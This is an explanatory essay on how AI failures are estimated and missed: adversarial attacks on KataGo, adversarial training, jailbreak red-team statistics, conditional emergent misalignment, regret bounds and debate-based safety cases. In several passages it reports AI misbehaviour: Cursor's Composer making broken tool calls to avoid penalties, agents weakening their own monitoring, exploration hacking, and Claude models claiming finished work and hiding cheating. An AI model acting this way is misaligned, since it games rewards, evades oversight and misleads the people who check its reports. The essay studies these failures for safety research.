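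Estimating how often a model fails requires a detector that decides which outputs count as failures, and detectors make mistakes. Angell and colleagues, who came closest to studying the kind of failure a developer worries about, list their fallible judges as a source of error. Keywords can mislead too, because a warning about a dangerous mixture may name the same ingredients as instructions for making it. Wu and Hilton suggest defining buggy code as code for which GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether it contains bugs. This makes the event precise enough to estimate, but the estimate is of how often GPT-4 would report a bug, which can differ from how often the code has one. Methods that search for failures are especially vulnerable to detector errors because they draw more of whatever the detector flags, including its false alarms. ARC treats the detector as a separate problem and hopes to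 solve it by other means.

The test inputs also have to match the inputs the model receives in use. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 requests of a certain kind, and that kind makes up one in a million test inputs. An accurate estimate from the test inputs would be a failure rate of one in a billion. If a new product makes such requests 1,000 times more common, the rate in use will be one in a million. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did, would give the estimation methods more realistic inputs, but those inputs would reflect only past use.

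Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible input some chance of appearing. If no input is more than K times as common in use as in this distribution, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate the developer estimates for the distribution. With K equal to a million, an estimate of 10⁻¹² would show that the model fails on at most one input in a million. Accurate estimates are therefore useful even for probabilities that seem too small to matter. This bound helps much less against someone who has found an input that makes the model fail and sends it repeatedly, because K could then be enormous.

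## Searching for failures on inputs that tests leave out

Replaying conversations and estimating rare failures both start from a description of the inputs a model will receive. If a model fails only on inputs that the description leaves out or gives almost no probability, no realistic sample will include the failure. Someone who looks for the failure, or who uses the model in a new way, may still find it easily.

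### Strong Go programs with a simple weakness

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search then examines how play could continue from them. With enough search, KataGo plays much better than the best humans.

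Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network to see what it would do in any position. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers added a simple rule to prevent this and trained another attacker, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

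The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo misjudged how much danger the ring was in. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It won about 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is already a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the attacker is bad at Go and amateurs can beat it. Normally, a player who beats someone stronger than you will beat you too. A rating based on ordinary games therefore did not reveal the weakness. Human experts also learned the attacker's strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

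KataGo played to win both in ordinary games and under attack, so it was not hiding anything. It probably had this weakness because it had practiced only against itself, and neither side had learned to threaten such rings. More games of the same kind would have added to the evidence of its strength without revealing the problem.

### What happened when the defenders retrained

KataGo's developer began adding positions with these rings to its training games in December 2022. The retrained versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against them in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They also tried two other defenses. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type that language models use.

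| Defender | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | A new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
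| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses had some effect. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions per move. But that attacker had used less than 5% as much computing as the defender, and it still won most games at 512 positions, where KataGo is already superhuman. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, so the programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

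In August 2026, Ke Jie, a Chinese Go professional with eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing deliberately bad, chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks are weaker evidence than the 2024 tests because he gave no win rates and did not say which versions of the programs had lost.

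### Adversarial training

Adversarial training usually has five steps:

1. Train the model in the ordinary way.
2. Search for inputs on which it fails. The searcher can be a person, another model or an optimization program.
3. Label these inputs with the correct answers.
4. Retrain the model on them, mixed with ordinary examples so that its usual performance doesn't suffer.
5. Search again for failures in the retrained model, and repeat.

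Ordinary training tries to raise the average of f(θ, x), the model's performance with parameters θ on input x. Adversarial training aims for

max over θ of [min over x in X of f(θ, x)],

where X is the class of inputs on which the model must not fail. Nobody can calculate the inner minimum for a large network, so developers use the worst input their search has found. The true minimum may be much lower. If a search finds nothing, the model may have no failures left, or the search may be too weak. Adversarial training also depends on correct labels, so it can't remove a failure that the evaluator doesn't recognize.

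*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to get very high reliability from a language model this way. The task was to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with one more sentence in which nobody was injured. One model wrote the sentences, and a classifier rejected any it flagged as possibly describing an injury. According to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the original aim was a system that never produced a sentence describing an injury, as far as its makers could tell.

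In the first round, contractors wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 reworded those passages. Finally, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers set the classifier's threshold so strictly that it rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, since the system could write another sentence whenever the classifier rejected one.

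After all three rounds, the average time contractors needed to find a failure had risen from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. The researchers also tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary passages. The original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 passages that described injuries. A developer who looked only at this test could not have told that the final classifier was harder to break.

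People could still find inputs that made both classifiers fail. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, below its limit of 0.18%, so it missed the injury. Redwood Research acknowledged that the training had not reduced the failure rate on random passages and that its first announcement had been too positive.

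Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks. Most of the contractors' passages were borderline cases, such as an indirect mention of an injury from the day before, so the classifier had little practice with obvious ones. The team had also updated the model only once while collecting the last set of attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tactics. The team used small models and thought a better-run project might get better results. A classifier that misunderstands a sentence will miss the injury however strongly it was trained to catch injuries, so these failures can happen without any bad intent in the model.

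### Does retraining close the holes or move them?

Later experiments suggest that adversarial training fixes some failures and makes others harder to find, but that it works best against attacks similar to those used in training. *Position* (2025), a paper on defenses with mathematical guarantees, describes a long cycle in which researchers defend a model against one type of attack and others then find another type that works. For example, adversarial training stopped attacks that altered an input in a single step, so attackers began to use several steps.

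*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking and a defending language model together. The researchers then tested the defender with established attack methods, including PAIR, which writes readable prompts, and GCG, which searches for strings of characters that don't have to make sense. The paper reports the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | PAIR | GCG |
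|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| After an earlier method, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| After the new method | 7.2% | 25.3% |

The new method was designed mainly for readable prompts and helped most with those. It also more than halved the success of GCG, though the older method did slightly better against that attack. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have greatly overestimated the new method's advantage over the older one.

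*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) followed attackers and defenders through eight generations in simulations of driving and of a humanoid robot. New attacks beat earlier defenses, and the defenders then partly recovered, though some failures persisted. In one phase the attacker began to target the new defense itself, which shows that a defense can create something new to attack. The researchers ran each simulation only once, so the order of events could easily differ in another run.

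Defenses can also weaken from one release to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which change in response to the model's answers. In campaigns of 50,000 attempts, fixed methods of disguising requests succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. They succeeded 2.72% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1.

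Part of that increase came from Fable 5.1 refusing fewer requests. It answered 76.4% of matched adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. Among the prompts each model answered, the success rates of one search-based attack were much closer, at 12.1% and 9.7%. But refusals didn't explain why the success rate of simple persuasion rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Developers therefore can't assume that a new version is as resistant to attack as the old one, though the comparison doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

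### Learning the wrong goal

A model can also fail on unfamiliar inputs when nobody is attacking it. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in use. The model may still pursue that goal competently, so this failure differs from a loss of capability.

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In the usual version, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the coin or to go to the right-hand end, just as the truthful reporter and the human simulator had the same training loss. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

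Even a test that moves the coin can be misleading, because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it doesn't show that the agent had partly learned the right goal. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

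In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024), a CoinRun agent could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved its results, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes. The internal state apparently didn't represent the coin. If so, even a perfectly truthful report of what the agent knew could not have warned anyone that it was about to miss the coin.

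This failure is easy to fix once someone thinks to vary the coin's position during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in testing. But developers of a language model may not know which of the many regularities in its training data they need to break.

### Aligned in chat but not in other contexts

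Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, models trained to write insecure code have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment. The treated models looked fine on standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", but gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training data.

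| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with poison in them | 0% | 8.7% when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when told to format answers as a Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | Near zero | 0.41% with the same formatting instruction |
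| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the prompt mentioned preparing a class |

The extra chat training in the third row reduced misalignment in both contexts, but a developer who ran only the standard questions would have thought it had removed the problem. Dubiński and colleagues note that their experiments were small and artificial. Their mixture of a few bad examples with many good ones is realistic, however, since any bad examples in a real training set will be heavily outnumbered.

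This may help explain the Anthropic result that Rogero described, in which RLHF removed misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Dubiński and colleagues cite the original 2025 study by MacDiarmid and others as another case of misalignment that depends on context. If safety training consists mostly of chats, a model may learn to behave well in chats without changing what it does when it has tools and a long task.

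The deception and sabotage in those models are a separate finding. A model that deliberately behaved well whenever it expected to be checked could show the same difference between chats and complex tasks, so we can't tell from the difference alone whether a model is faking. The fish experiment is easier to interpret, because a model that wanted to hide its goals from testers would have no reason to reveal them whenever someone mentioned fishing.

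Dubiński and colleagues also found gaps in the method that had worked best for Anthropic, telling the model during training that the bad behavior was acceptable. The wording of that instruction can become a cue for bad behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When the same instruction appeared in testing, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a different experiment, even an instruction with the opposite meaning brought back the bad behavior. Anthropic's training probably used the model's own answers and included its reasoning, and both reduced the effect without removing it.

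### Do contrived inputs matter?

One objection is that every complex system fails on some input, and researchers found the failures in this section by searching for them. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes a similar point by comparing AIs to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for real use even though they make mistakes on deliberately altered pictures that would not fool a person.

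The objection is correct that the existence of a bad input shows little by itself. The importance of such inputs depends on how often they arise in use, which can be very different from how often they arise by chance. Suppose a chatbot fails only on a wording that would turn up by accident less than once in a trillion conversations. If 1,000 people learn the wording and each uses it ten times a day, the chatbot will fail 10,000 times a day. Finding a failure may take a lot of computing, as it did in Go, but other people can then reproduce it with almost no effort.

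Ordinary users can also send these inputs without meaning any harm. Questions about fishing trips and requests for Python strings seem contrived only next to a short list of standard test questions. A company that builds a coding tool on a chatbot might include the formatting instruction in every request. The model's failure rate in that product would then be its rate with the instruction, however rare the instruction was in the developer's tests.

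A system can also create the inputs itself. If the developers of the story writer had trained it to produce sentences that the injury classifier accepts, then over millions of attempts the training might have found many sentences like the one about exploding eyes, even though nobody was trying to fool the classifier. Agents also affect what they see next. The CoinRun agent's mistake of running past the coin left it stuck at a wall. An agent that works alone for days has many more chances to get into a situation that nobody tested.

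None of this matters much to someone who uses KataGo to study their own games, because the positions come from ordinary play, nobody is trying to trick the program, and a bad suggestion does little harm.

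## When average performance is enough

Many uses of AI tolerate occasional mistakes as well as studying Go with KataGo does. In 2021 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", described such cases in general terms as the low-stakes setting. In this setting, any small number of decisions has little effect, and developers can retrain the model before harm accumulates. Only average behavior over a long period matters, so this is the setting that suits typical-case methods best.

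Developers in a low-stakes setting don't have to anticipate difficult inputs. They can keep training the model on the decisions that come up in use, and if the inputs change, it does badly for a while and then adapts. This works only if no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people.

### How much value a system can lose

Suppose a system makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at decision t and behaves as an aligned model would from then on. Let ρ be the largest difference that the choice of output can make to Uₜ at any one decision. Let k be the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions, so that what happens at decision t can influence the model by decision t + k. Christiano's goal was to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to the order of

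ρk√T.

The average loss per decision is then about ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If ρ is $100 and k is 1,000, the total loss is at most about $1 billion over 100 million decisions, or $10 per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, the limit on the total rises to about $10 billion, but the limit on the average falls to $1. The table ignores constant factors and keeps ρ at $100.

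| Decisions before retraining takes effect | Average loss over 100 million decisions | Average loss over 10 billion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $100 |

Correcting mistakes ten times faster reduces the average loss as much as running the system for 100 times as many decisions. The bottom row is uninformative, because no decision can lose more than $100 anyway. In general the bound is useful only once T is well above k².

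Christiano's bound is cautious. In its survey of earlier results, *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) reports that for convex losses and a fixed delay, the best achievable loss grows with √(kT) instead of k√T. With k at 1,000 and 100 million decisions, the loss would be about $0.32 per decision instead of $10.

The difference matters for a busy product, where k can be huge even if retraining takes little time. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next training step. That puts k at about 25 to 33 million. Christiano's bound would be useless for Tab until people had used it for thousands of years,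 but the √(kT) rate would bring the average loss below 2% of ρ within a year. ρ is tiny in any case, since a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion.

### Why the bound might hold

The argument for the bound starts by splitting the total loss into separate decisions. If yₜ is the system's output and yₜ* is the aligned model's, the total loss is the sum of

Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ)

over all T decisions. The terms add up in this way because Uₜ already assumes aligned behavior after decision t, so each mistake is counted once. Keeping this sum small is a standard problem in online learning, the study of systems that learn while making decisions.

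The standard proof needs a convex loss, which means a straight line between any two points on the loss curve never passes below the curve. Gradient descent on such a curve can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so nobody has proved the bound for them.

Christiano gives a heuristic argument for expecting something similar. If gradient descent fails to find the best model, this hurts aligned and misaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method also has to come with an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than a misaligned one, and that explanation would provide most of what the bound requires. Christiano knew of no experiments that contradicted this view but was prepared to change it if some did.

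The proof also assumes that someone can calculate Uₜ. But the consequences of a decision may take years to appear, so a developer can at best aim to match an aligned model's expected performance, given what people know at the time.

### What retraining leaves uncorrected

If the setting is low-stakes, two of the problems with typical-case evidence mostly disappear. Distribution shift does harm only until the model adapts. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would start losing reward as soon as the coins moved, and further training would teach it to collect them. Rare failures matter even less. A failure that happens once in ten million decisions and costs at most $100 adds no more than $0.00001 to the average cost per decision, even if nobody finds it.

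Mistakes by the evaluator remain, because the bound assumes that training rewards the right thing. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give a version that allows for errors:

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ε′ is the share of decisions that the system still gets wrong after training. The second term grows in proportion to T, so it sets a floor on the average loss. With ρ at $100 and ε′ at 1%, the floor is $1 per decision. Over a trillion decisions the first term falls to $0.10 per decision, but the second is still $1. An evaluator that misjudges 1% of ordinary answers may also produce a much larger ε′, because training favors the answers it overrates.

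Cursor saw this happen with Composer, a coding agent that it retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report benefits, including 3% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But Cursor discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, for example by sending a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It later learned to ask the user questions instead of attempting risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

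Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use, because users who want to get something done will object. That is plausible for a coding agent that stops editing code, but less so for the booking agent that put a user's name on someone else's reservation, since the user was pleased with the result. Frequent retraining on ratings from such users would only teach the fault sooner. The model then doesn't have to handle new situations correctly the first time, but the evaluator still has to judge them correctly.

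Christiano also warned that a low-stakes world could still go badly wrong. If governments and infrastructure had so many safeguards that any big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, no single decision by an AI could do much damage. But if people couldn't understand the combined effect of the pieces, things could get steadily worse while every step looked acceptable. On a smaller scale, a coding agent could make thousands of edits that each pass review but together leave a company with software that nobody can maintain.

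### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case that relies on the low-stakes setting and also tries to address the evaluator's mistakes. The hypothetical system is slightly better than people at AI research, and it might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. One copy answers staff questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and loses everything else when the staff reset the data center.

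The developer trains the system through debate. Two AIs argue about whether an answer is right, a human or a model of a human judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. To save the judge's time, the debaters focus on one disputed part of the argument, then one part of that, until the question is small enough to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the version Buhl and colleagues had in mind. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, an estimator gives each one a probability, and the prover uses these probabilities to choose which subclaim to debate next. This is meant to stop a debater from winning with an argument whose flaw neither side has the computing power to find.

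The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play close to the best possible strategy.
2. Debaters who play that way give wrong answers in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The first claim needs what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that untried strategies wouldn't earn the model much more reward. A model that never tries a certain strong counterargument is never rewarded for it, so it can't learn to use it. Nobody yet knows how to provide such a guarantee. Suggestions include training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring, and training one debater further while keeping the other fixed, to see whether the first starts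 to win more often.

A model might avoid exploring on purpose. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could do so, although simple forms of resistance were detectable. Someone who thinks scheming is unlikely can worry less about deliberate resistance, but training can also settle on a mediocre strategy by accident. Buhl and colleagues had no good evidence against that either.

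### Human error in the debate argument

The second claim depends on how accurate the judges are. Buhl and colleagues expected random mistakes to average out over training, so they focused on systematic ones. They limited the system to questions about AI research, excluded those that involve value judgments, and proposed testing judges in fields such as mathematics where the right answers are known. Judges who do well in mathematics may still misjudge research plans, and it isn't clear how low the error rate needs to be. They expected this to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish.

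*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests a partial remedy. Suppose judges are wrong on at most one question in 1,000, but nobody knows which. The debater attacking a claim could then overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up no more than a thousandth of the total. A claim would win only if its argument survived every set of errors of that size. It is hard to decide which questions the total should include. Judges may be wrong on one in 1,000 of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer most debates toward the ones judges get wrong.

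*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol with a guarantee for each question instead of an average over many. Suppose a conclusion counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and a debater lists two-thirds of them as support. If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers don't belong there, so checking one at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing the error. If the debater lists only 50 papers out of 99, one mistake could reverse the result, and under the rules the debater loses for relying on such a fragile argument.

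With three levels of subclaims like the two-thirds example, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and about 190 debates would raise that to 95%. Because this worst-case method treats the human judge's answers as correct by definition, it can extend good judgment to harder questions but can't improve that judgment.

### From a low error rate to safety

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assumed that every remaining error would be as harmful as possible, since nobody knows where the judges' blind spots are. They then argued that sabotaging a research project would take many bad actions. Suppose it takes ten in a run of 1,000 actions, and the system makes one error per 1,000 actions on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. If a shared cause makes them occur in groups of ten, the chance is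 nearly 10% at the same average error rate.

Resetting the data center is meant to stop errors from building up across runs. A separate checker debates the finished paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time. However, a mistake that the checker consistently misses could survive every round.

The argument fails in high-stakes uses, where a few errors can be ruinous and retraining comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggested two ways to extend it. One is to apply the same checks to many candidate actions before the system takes any of them. The other is to find contexts in which the model would behave badly, perhaps with the tools developed for exploration guarantees, and use those contexts to make training data that closely resembles real use. They also hoped that judges would make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about trivial ones. They were far from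 confident in these ideas and didn't think current techniques could support a strong safety case even for low-stakes uses.

### Questions for deciding whether the stakes are low

Whether average performance is enough depends partly on whether people can undo the worst thing the system might do. Ordinary regret bounds allow any number of serious mistakes as long as the average loss goes to zero, which makes no sense if one mistake can cause irreparable catastrophe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies systems that can consult a mentor and must avoid irreparable harm. It proves that, in general, such a system must either keep asking for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The system can safely ask less and less often if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn and what is safe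 in one situation is usually safe in similar ones.

Most things that agents do are reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents built on its models and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each action separately, so the figure doesn't cover harm from a series of reversible steps. It is also an average over many customers, so a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its only copy of a database should consider the risk to that particular database.

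The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before someone notices a mistake and corrects it. If a coding agent makes 1,000 edits a day and a security flaw it keeps introducing stays hidden for a year, k is 365,000 for that flaw, even if the developer retrains the agent every five hours. If nobody ever discovers the flaw, it belongs in the term that retraining can't reduce. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. A customer who can't retrain a model should count the decisions it makes before someone can switch it off or go back to an older version.

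The stakes are higher when many copies can make the same mistake together. One trading program that sells at the wrong moment barely affects the market, but 10,000 copies that react to the same false report could crash it. In that case, the largest loss from a single decision understates the stakes. Shared mistakes can also mislead people who rely on the copies for evidence. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of ten AI-written papers that all find the next model safe. If each had an independent 20% chance of being misleading, all ten would mislead about once in ten million times. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they all mislead 20% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing debate protocols don't handle such correlations well, and that a developer might release a dangerous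 model before anyone finds the mistake. Even an offline research assistant is therefore low-stakes only if nobody makes an irreversible decision based on its papers.

The low-stakes argument assumes that feedback reaches the model intact, so it matters whether the system can affect its own training or monitoring. An agent that can edit logs, change its tests or turn off a monitor may disrupt that feedback even without a long-term plan. OpenAI's agents did this when they took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring. Composer had no such access, but its broken tool calls still determined which of its failures Cursor trained on.

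## Choosing methods when scheming is thought unlikely

A developer who thinks scheming is unlikely still has to decide how much effort to put into worst-case methods, and whether to rely on a particular system without them. David Wheaton, for example, has put the chance that deceptive alignment emerges by default in transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) at under 1%. Even if that estimate is right, it does not cover models that pursue reward directly and exploit mistakes in how people grade them, and Wheaton accepted that such models could become dangerous.

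### The case for typical-case methods

Shlegeris points out in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that gradient descent does not search for harmful models, so the danger depends on how common they are among the models it might find. If half of those models are acceptable, training has a 50% chance of producing an acceptable one, and a change that halves the share of bad models halves the risk. By this reasoning, a counterexample like those in the ELK report is a weak objection to a training method if real training seldom produces the bad reporter it describes.

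Gradient descent selects for models that score well. Suppose one in 1,000 of the models it could reach exploits an evaluator's blind spot, and doing so raises the score. Training may then produce such a model far more often than once in 1,000 runs, just as best-of-n sampling finds rare bad answers. The risk depends on how common bad models are among those that score well, which in turn depends on the labels.

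Some researchers expect most high-scoring models to be good. *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article in the AI publication *Transformer*, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Garriga-Alonso thinks models already understand human values fairly well because they learn from human writing. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. But a model that understands people isn't necessarily honest, since a human simulator understands them well too.

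Others rely on finding and fixing problems as they arise. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, did much better on an automated alignment audit than the Claude models from that May. In the audit, one model tries to get another to misbehave in a given scenario, and a third judges the result. After Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests, the model noticed fewer of them and also misbehaved less, which is evidence that it had not simply learned to behave well when tested.

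Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) turns this approach into a plan for systems about as capable as human experts. Developers would audit each model with perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods. If any method gave a warning, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release. The plan does without highly confident arguments for safety because the theory behind them is unlikely to be ready in time.

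How well this works depends on how common bad models are. Suppose the audits catch 99% of bad models and pass every good one. If 10% of training runs produce a bad model, about one in 900 of the models that pass will be bad. If 90% of runs do, the figure is about one in 12. Anthropic acknowledges that repeated attempts select for models that get past the audits, and that the plan will start to fail once systems reason much better than people do.

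Monitoring can also be more effective than trying to prevent every failure. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Barak compares it to a burglar alarm. Someone who wants dangerous help from a model has to get past its refusals only once, but has to avoid detection on every query. A monitor can also be more sensitive than a refusal rule, because a false alarm leads to an investigation and doesn't interrupt the user. But monitoring is useful only if someone can respond before the damage is done.

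Worst-case research may never succeed. Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Christiano also estimated that its work over the next few years might reduce the overall risk from, say, 20% to 19.6%. That could justify a small organization, especially since Christiano thought that if the approach was failing, there was a good chance of finding out within a year. But the research doesn't give developers a tool for checking a model that is ready for release now.

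### Research that looks right but isn't

John Wentworth thinks that plausible but wrong research is more likely than scheming to cause disaster. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he criticizes work on AI control, which develops safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them. He imagines a company that asks an early powerful AI how to align a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the proposal safely, because testing it would require building the superintelligence. The company concludes that it has solved the problem and builds the superintelligence.

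In one version of the story, someone uses good tools to check whether the early AI is scheming and concludes, perhaps correctly, that it isn't, but its proposal is still wrong. In another, researchers ask the AI to look for flaws in its own proposal, and it finds arguments that satisfy them because such arguments are easier to find than a real solution.

Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of AI control, replied that stopping early AIs from sabotaging research or escaping seems clearly useful, and was not persuaded that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort. He also favored work on getting useful research from models that aren't scheming, but thought it needed somewhat different techniques. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two still disagreed about whether scheming by early AIs is likely and hard to fix. Anyone who thinks scheming is unlikely is closer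 to Wentworth on this point, and so has more reason to worry about slop.

Another commenter tried the argument with made-up numbers. If early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 99% chance, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9%. Halving the first risk raises that chance to 0.95%, while reducing the second to 98% raises it to 1.8%, a gain 18 times as large. The commenter concluded that both kinds of research are worth funding. The comparison depends heavily on the 99% figure. If both risks were 10%, halving either would help equally.

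A third commenter asked how an AI could make real breakthroughs in physics and still produce slop about alignment. Wentworth expected this because physicists can test a breakthrough, while alignment work is hard to check, so training rewards whatever suits the evaluators' biases. The AI needn't know that its work is bad. A language model that imitates mediocre researchers can write what they would write without considering what a better researcher would write.

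Ryan Greenblatt's experience with AI models fits this prediction. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he describes using Claude Opus 4.5, which had done very well in Anthropic's audits, and its successor, Opus 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 often stopped early and reported that it had finished. When Greenblatt asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it immediately admitted that it hadn't. Another time, a model combined several attempts at a task without mentioning that one had got its high score by blatant cheating, though it said so as soon as he asked.

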